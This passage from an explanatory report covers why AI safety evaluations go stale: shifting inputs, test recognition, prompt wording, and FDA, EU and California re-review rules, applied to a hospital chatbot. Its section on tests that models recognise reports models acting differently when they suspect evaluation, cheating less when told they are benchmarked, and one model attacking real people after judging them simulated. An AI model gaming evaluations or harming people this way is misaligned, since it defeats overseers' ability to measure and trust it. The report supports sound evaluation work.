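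If u is 0.5, there are 20 medication questions for every 90 routine ones, so medication questions rise from 10% to about 18% of the total. If the harm rate for each type of question stays the same, the overall harm rate rises from 0.85% to 1.14%, even though neither the chatbot nor the problems that patients call about have changed. Repeating the June test would give 0.85% again, because requests from the telephone line contain no follow-ups to the chatbot's answers.

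In this example, the hospital could solve the problem by measuring the mix of inputs after the chatbot's launch, because the number of follow-ups soon settles. It would need to measure again if it changed the model. Slower feedback may not settle as easily. Patients who get good answers may bring harder questions, and people who find a way around the safeguards may share it. Preliminary experiments in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested only a modest effect in ordinary chat, but they could not cover months of such learning.

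### Tests that the model recognises

A test request can differ from a real one even when both are sent on the same day for the same task. The test scenario may look artificial or its files may be too tidy, and many recent models detect such clues.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe tests of unreleased models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and conclude that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

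The 96% measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how often it concluded that it was or then acted differently. We would also need the same figure for real use, because if the model raised the possibility equally often there, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real requests.

If a model does behave differently in tests, though, time-invariance doesn't help. The model could give safe answers to every test and harmful answers to real patients, in both June and December. Repeating the test would produce the same good result, and the model would pass the shift test. To reweight the results, the evaluators would have to split every type of request into a test version and a real version, and they would have tried only the test versions, so all of the hospital's traffic would be untested.

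Evaluators could rely only on the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. But if the 96% rate of suspicion applied to a test of 1,000 requests, only 40 would remain. If the model gave no harmful responses to those 40, evaluators could conclude only that the harm rate is below about 7%, with 95% confidence. Those 40 might also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being easier.

The evidence on how recognising a test affects models' behaviour is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes direct evidence of this from Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card. When researchers suppressed some of the model's internal features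 associated with fake or suspicious content, it mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more often. We would expect this if recognising a test made the model behave better, although suppressing the features could also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in one environment that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who tested Fable 5.2 only with this line would have underestimated its cheating rate without the line by a factor of about five. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice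 calls the results very tentative. But the difference between the two models suggests that a developer who had shown that such labels did not affect Fable 5.1 could not assume the same of Fable 5.2.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was measuring changed their performance substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was right and in the other when it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps also guessed the objective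 wrongly most often.

These results are compatible. The line that peralice added revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at the objective as well as disclosing the test. If a model's behaviour depends on its guess about what the evaluators want, the same model could look safer than it is in one evaluation and more dangerous than it is in another. So the hospital has no standard correction to apply to the developer's 0.4%.

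In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. An AI investigator produced these figures by examining the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. This criticism seems fair, because the size of the effect matters much more to someone relying on the audit than how often the model suspects a test.

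*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. An evaluation method that worked on earlier models in a family may therefore stop working on later ones.

It would be a mistake to ignore a bad result just because the model thought it was in a simulation. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as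 important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Repeating and rewording the same question

Real users also word their questions differently from evaluators, and from each other. If small changes in wording affect the response, evaluators' requests may not be similar enough to users' requests for reweighting to work, even when they look alike.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies two concepts from psychological testing to language models. Test–retest reliability is the stability of scores across repeats of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between versions of a test that should be equivalent. Lin cites earlier studies in which trivial formatting changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another study, relabelling two options in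 a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

More recent models can be much more stable. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. They asked about each amount 50 times to find the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount at which the model has no preference. They repeated this with reordered options, different answer formats, 37 rewritten prompts and 31 irrelevant additions, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer.

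The figures below are in game tokens, and a higher figure means a less stable model. The first column shows the standard deviation over repeated measurements, and the other columns show the largest difference between versions.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Rewritten prompt | Irrelevant additions | Order of options | Amounts asked together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
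| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 |

Opus 5 was less stable than the other models in Mikaelson and colleagues' figures, although they write that it is "substantially more stable". Its certainty equivalent moved by almost 1.5 tokens on a 10-token scale, depending on whether they asked about all the amounts in one conversation or in separate ones. An evaluator using one format would get a noticeably different result from a user using the other, even with the same model on the same day.

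The zeros for the other models are less reassuring because the researchers kept only the 80% of versions that varied least in each set of rewritten prompts and irrelevant additions. This leaves out about seven of the 37 rewrites and six of the 31 additions. Dropping outliers makes sense for describing a model's typical behaviour, but in a safety evaluation the few wordings that produce unusual behaviour may matter most.

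The task also has an answer that a model can calculate. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they are more likely to work out each option's expected value and choose the higher one. No such formula can answer a patient's question about chest pain. The researchers warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent, or in situations that matter for safety.

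Evaluators should therefore vary the wording as well as repeat each request. Suppose that half of all wordings of a medication question have a harm rate of 0% and the other half 8%. Sending one wording 1,000 times would give a precise estimate of either 0% or 8%, not the average of 4%. Sending 1,000 different wordings once each would give about 4%.

### Evaluations built from real traffic

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by testing the model on requests that people have really sent, as in OpenAI's deployment simulations, described earlier. The test then includes each type of request in its real proportion and wording, and the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

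The forecasts are useful but not precise. Even without the differences in tools that caused OpenAI's worst miss, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If the hospital's forecast were 0.4% and could be off by that factor in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.16% to 1%. That may be good enough to decide whether to launch a chatbot, but not to tell whether an update had doubled the harm rate. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have larger errors, but they address the harder problem of predicting behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

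Tools matter less for a chatbot that only answers questions, so the hospital might do better than OpenAI did in its worst case. To test an agent that books appointments or reads patients' records, the hospital would need realistic copies of the booking and records systems. If a copy returned odd errors, they could also reveal to the agent that it was being tested.

A more basic problem, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that outside evaluators generally can't use this kind of evidence, because users' conversations are private and companies usually can't share them. The companies selling the models therefore have the best data. The hospital is better placed than most outsiders because it may have its own patients' messages. If its privacy rules allow, it could remove identifying details from a few thousand recent messages and send them to the chatbot again. Its staff would still have to judge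 the responses.

The sampled messages also go out of date. A sample from June represents December's requests only if the stream of requests is stationary, so replaying it in December would reveal changes in the system but not in what patients send. Drawing a fresh sample each month would solve this. Replaying whole conversations is harder, because the earlier replies came from the model running at the time, and a new model's replies might have led the patient to ask something else.

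Ordinary traffic also contains few examples of the rarest and most serious situations. Developers can supplement it with tests based on real failures. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into adversarial evaluations. The company says improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. But developers can't use a collection of past failures to estimate an overall harm rate, because its requests are much more dangerous than average.

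The hospital could estimate the chatbot's overall harm rate from a random sample of recent messages, and separately use a fixed set of dangerous requests to check for specific failures. If attempts to misuse the chatbot make up 1 in 10,000 messages, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none.

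## When should an evaluation be run again?

The hospital could repeat the safety evaluation whenever the system changes, or at fixed intervals. Regulators use both approaches. The first depends on someone noticing each change, while the second can leave the hospital relying on an outdated result until the next test.

### Locked algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide when a modified medical device needs a new review. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if the same input always produces the same output and using the algorithm doesn't change it. An adaptive algorithm may give different outputs for the same inputs before and after an update, and comparing those outputs is a shift test.

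If a system handles each input separately and without randomness, it is locked exactly when it is time-invariant. For other systems, being locked is stricter than being time-invariant. A delay line follows a fixed rule, but its output depends on what it has stored, so it is time-invariant without being locked. The same is true of an adaptive algorithm whose learning process never changes. A chatbot that draws its tokens at random isn't locked either, even if nobody changes it, unless we compare the probabilities of its responses instead of single responses.

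A manufacturer can still update a locked algorithm by hand, so "locked" means only that the algorithm stays the same between updates. In 2019 nearly all FDA-authorised AI devices were locked, and a manufacturer that wanted to change the algorithm would probably have needed another review. The FDA's software rules required one for changes that could cause significant harm, affect the controls against such harm, or significantly affect the device's clinical performance.

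The 2019 paper also covers changes in what the device is used for. A manufacturer might retrain its algorithm, make it accept scans from another company's CT machines, or extend it from adults to children. Retraining could make premise 4 of the hospital's inference (time-invariance) false. New scanners and younger patients could make premises 2 and 3 false, because the device would receive inputs unlike those in the test. A rule that covered only software changes would not apply when a clinic started using an unchanged device on children.

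### Predetermined change control plans

Reviewing every significant change separately would slow down improvements to software that its maker retrains often. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), final guidance for AI devices, recommends three parts:

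- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and gives the criteria that a new version must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The manufacturer can release a change without a new submission if the plan lists it and the manufacturer has followed the protocol. If a planned change fails its performance criteria, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission before releasing it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

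The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same basic arrangement. An international forum of device regulators has since published its own guidance on such plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

These plans let a manufacturer reuse the FDA's permission, but each new version still has to pass its own test. Suppose the maker of a medical chatbot plans to retrain it every three months, and its protocol requires the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate to be below 0.8%. A new version with 4 harmful responses in 1,000 would fail, because its upper limit is about 1%. A version with 20 in 5,000 has the same measured rate of 0.4%, but would pass because its upper limit is about 0.6%.

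The manufacturer might want to save money by testing every version on the same questions. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a project with the University of California, San Francisco, to design methods that allow this. But repeated testing gives bad updates more chances to pass. If each of 20 bad updates has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the questions can make this worse, because the manufacturer learns from each result and may improve the score without improving the model's answers to other questions.

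### Changes that nobody announces

A change control plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If a device runs on another company's language model, that company may change the model without telling the manufacturer. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, raises this problem but sets no requirements. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates by the model's developer, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

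Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the current quality rules require new verification after a design change, but a generative AI device's performance may drift without such a change. The FDA paper suggests periodic benchmarking, clinician review of sampled responses, and monitoring for declining performance. It also asks whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

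Regular testing can catch unannounced changes, but only after a delay. Suppose changes arrive at a constant rate of λ per year and the hospital retests every L years. At a time t after the last test, the chance that something has changed is 1 − exp(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time that the hospital spends relying on a result from before a change:

1 − (1 − exp(−λL))/(λL)

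The average rate in Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability study was 0.86 changes a year. At that rate, the deployed model would differ from the one last tested, on average, 33% of the time with yearly tests, 19% with six-monthly tests and 3.5% with monthly tests. These figures overstate the problem because many changes are harmless, but they leave out short faults that end before the next test. A test every six months has only about a 2% chance of falling within a four-day change like the one to Claude Code's system prompt.

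Repeating the June requests on a schedule also doesn't protect premise 3, because it can't reveal whether patients still ask the same things.

| What happens | Premise that fails | Retesting after known changes | Repeating the same test on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider announces a new version | 4 | Catches it before use, if there is enough notice | Catches it at the next test |
| The provider changes the system silently | 4 | Misses it | May catch it at the next test |
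| A fault lasts four days | 4 | Misses it unless someone notices | Usually misses it |
| Patients' accounts accumulate memory | 4 | Misses it | Catches it only if the test includes old accounts |
| Patients ask different things | 3 | Misses it unless the rule covers changes in use | Misses it |
| Doctors lower a recommended dose | 5 | Misses it | Catches it if the graders use the new dose |

The best monitoring plan therefore looks at inputs as well as results. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, in early 2025 the FDA was already urging manufacturers to plan how they would identify changes in performance and possible causes, such as shifts in input data.

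### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union combines the two approaches for the most capable general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires providers of these models to assess "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers that sign it can meet this duty. Before putting a model on the market, a provider carries out a full risk assessment and gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold, so the provider has to state some of the premises behind its evaluation.

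The provider has to repeat the assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. The Code's examples include:

- one of the conditions listed in the report has come about;
- the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per response;
- people are using the model differently, or companies have built it into different systems;
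- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new developments cast doubt on whether the evaluations apply to real use.

If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The triggers for a new assessment are broad. Changes in how people use the model are relevant to premises 2 and 3. The last example could apply if researchers discovered that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

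A provider must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, what its tools and access allow it to do) have not changed since the last report. It can also skip one if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the provider has identified.

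The exception for unchanged models makes the schedule less effective at catching silent changes. A scheduled test is most valuable when the provider wrongly believes that nothing has changed, but a provider with that belief would also think it could skip the update. In August 2025 Anthropic's evaluations did not show the degradation that users were reporting, so a provider in that position could have claimed the exception in good faith. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring continued monitoring after release and lighter tests between full assessments, at points that the provider chooses and justifies.

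The Code allows two kinds of reuse. A provider repeating an assessment doesn't have to redo the parts that are still appropriate. A provider also has lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model, because it relies on the model's resemblance to a reference model that has met the Code's criteria. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this status depends partly on comparable benchmark performance and can exempt a model from external evaluation.

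Benchmark scores alone would be weak grounds for such an exemption, because some of the models Guo and colleagues fine-tuned stopped refusing most of the requests they had previously refused, with little loss of accuracy. But the provider must justify the comparison in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least question it.

The hospital would get limited help from these rules. A few wrong answers about medicines probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk, and the duties fall on providers of models, not on those who build systems from them. The assessment should consider the software a model will foreseeably be part of, but it wouldn't measure this chatbot's harm rate.

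### California's SB 53 and the companies' policies

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on September 29, 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), mainly uses changes to the model as the trigger for new reports. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers, with annual revenues over $500 million, must also assess catastrophic risks before or at the time of deployment (National Law Review). Such risks include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

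The effect of this rule depends on the meaning of "substantially". OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so it might have concluded under such a rule that it needed no new report. The law leaves much of this decision to large developers, who must explain in their safety frameworks how they make it. They must also review those frameworks every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But the law sets no interval for reassessing an unmodified released model, even if its users have changed completely.

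The companies' own policies have used more precise triggers. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment when automated tests showed an improvement equivalent to four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient training), or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgement and let earlier reports stand until a significant change in deployment, such as releasing the weights, made them no longer reasonably applicable.

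Thresholds of this kind suit dangerous capabilities, which tend to grow with compute and training. They are less useful for a behaviour like sycophancy, which can get much worse in an update that adds little capability.

| Rule | Trigger | Interval | Reuse of earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | A planned change to the device | No fixed interval | Permission carries over if the new version passes the agreed tests |
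| EU Code of Practice | Grounds to doubt the earlier explanation, or a deliberate change that gives such grounds | Six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions | Parts that are still appropriate, and lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | None for the model, yearly for a large developer's framework | No new report for models without substantial changes |

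### Continuous monitoring by outsiders

Outsiders can also test models without waiting for a provider or regulator to decide that a test is due. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for longitudinal monitoring, which means asking models the same wide range of questions every day or week and keeping the answers. They are mainly concerned with chatbots' influence on politics. Researchers can't find out now what a chatbot would have said about an election two years ago, so someone has to collect the answers at the time.

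Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, queries models about hundreds of topics every week. In August 2025 it found signs that GPT-4.1 was refusing many more requests related to Israel. A month later, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose, then returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such data can't prove what caused these changes, but suggest that the companies' policy decisions may have. A test every six months would almost certainly have missed the change in GPT-5.

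The most immediate objection to running an evaluation every week is the number of requests it takes. Metaxa and Engler found that a reliable result requires repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Testing five models on 300 topics each week, with one prompt per topic and 20 repeats, would take about 1.6 million requests a year. Even then, a refusal rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points for each prompt, so only a large change would be noticeable in a single week.

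Metaxa and Engler propose that researchers share the infrastructure and that companies offer them cheaper access. Monitors could also run a daily fingerprint for a few dollars a year and send extra prompts when it changes. But the fingerprint couldn't replace the weekly questions, because it can miss changes such as a new filter on political topics.

Testing so many topics also produces false alarms. Five models, 300 topics and 52 weeks give 78,000 comparisons a year. At the 5% level, about 3,900 would be significant even if nothing had changed, so we should expect some topics to show a sudden rise that disappears a week later. Monitors can rule out most of these by repeating the flagged prompts. If the second test uses a 0.1% level, only about four false alarms a year would remain. The prompts have to be repeated immediately, because a real change may also be over within a week.

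The problem of access is harder to solve. Outsiders usually test new accounts, so they don't see how a chatbot responds to someone whose preferences it has stored for a year. Metaxa and Engler also expect some companies to threaten researchers with legal action, and they want legislators to protect independent testing.

The EU Code already offers some of this protection for research on systemic risks. A provider that signs it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model versions, including those with the fewest safeguards. The provider can't take legal action in retaliation against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But it doesn't have to give this access for "similarly safe or safer" models.

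For the hospital, outside monitoring mainly supports premise 4. A public record of when a model changed would help every customer, but only the hospital can see what its patients ask.

### A procedure for one chatbot

The hospital can combine quick, frequent checks with an occasional full evaluation. Suppose it accepts a harm rate of up to 1.2%, and in its own June evaluation it finds the rates from the earlier example: 0.5% for routine questions, 4% for medication questions, and 0.85% overall with a 90/10 mix.

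| Step | When | What prompts further action | Premises supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the configuration and take the first fingerprint | During the June evaluation | Any recorded setting changes | 1 (same system) and 4 (time-invariance) |
| Repeat the fingerprint | Daily | A significant difference that appears again on a second test | 4 |
| Sort 500 recent requests by type | Monthly | Medication questions exceed 17%, or a new type appears | 2 (similar requests) and 3 (stationary inputs) |
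| Rerun the full evaluation | When a check calls for it, or after six months | The harm rate exceeds 1.2% | All five |

The record should include the snapshot's name, the provider, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the filters and tools, the memory settings and the date given to the model. The evaluators should send their requests by the same route as patients' requests, so they test the system patients will use. The hospital can check the record whenever its own staff change something. For parts it doesn't control, it could ask for a contract that requires the provider to give notice of changes.

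A daily test at the 5% level would give about 18 false alarms a year, so the hospital could use a 0.1% level, which would give about one every three years. It should test at different times of day and from several accounts, in case the provider sends different accounts to different servers. If a difference appears again on a second test, the hospital should stop relying on the June result. Until the new evaluation is finished, a nurse could check the chatbot's answers about medication, since these carry the most risk.

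The limit for medication questions comes from reweighting. If m is their share of requests, the expected harm rate is 0.5% + 3.5% × m, which reaches 1.2% when m is 20%. When the true share is 20%, an estimate from 500 requests has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points and would fall below 17% only about 5% of the time. The hospital should therefore act when the estimate reaches 17%.

While the estimate is below 17%, the hospital can reweight the June results instead of testing again. Once it reaches 17%, the hospital should rerun the evaluation with more medication questions to get a more precise rate.

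The rule for new types of request has to be stricter. If every response to an untested type were harmful, the overall rate would pass 1.2% once that type made up about 0.35% of requests, or fewer than two messages in the monthly sample. When staff find even one or two messages of an untested type, they should send the model a few hundred test requests of that type.

Each full evaluation needs about 2,700 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.85% to 1.7%. It should include new wordings and accounts of several ages, and the graders should follow current medical advice. Afterwards, the hospital records the configuration again and takes a new fingerprint, so that later checks compare the system with the version just tested.

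The six-month limit is for changes that the daily and monthly checks miss, such as a filter that affects only questions about drug doses, or patients asking harder questions of the same type. If the daily fingerprints catch 80% of system changes, and the 20% they miss occur at a rate of 0.17 per year, the hospital would spend about 4% of its time relying on a result that predates an unnoticed change, compared with 19% without the fingerprints. If the provider offers neither log-probabilities nor control over temperature, the hospital would need a more expensive comparison of text samples, or would have to repeat the full evaluation about every five weeks to keep that figure at 4%.
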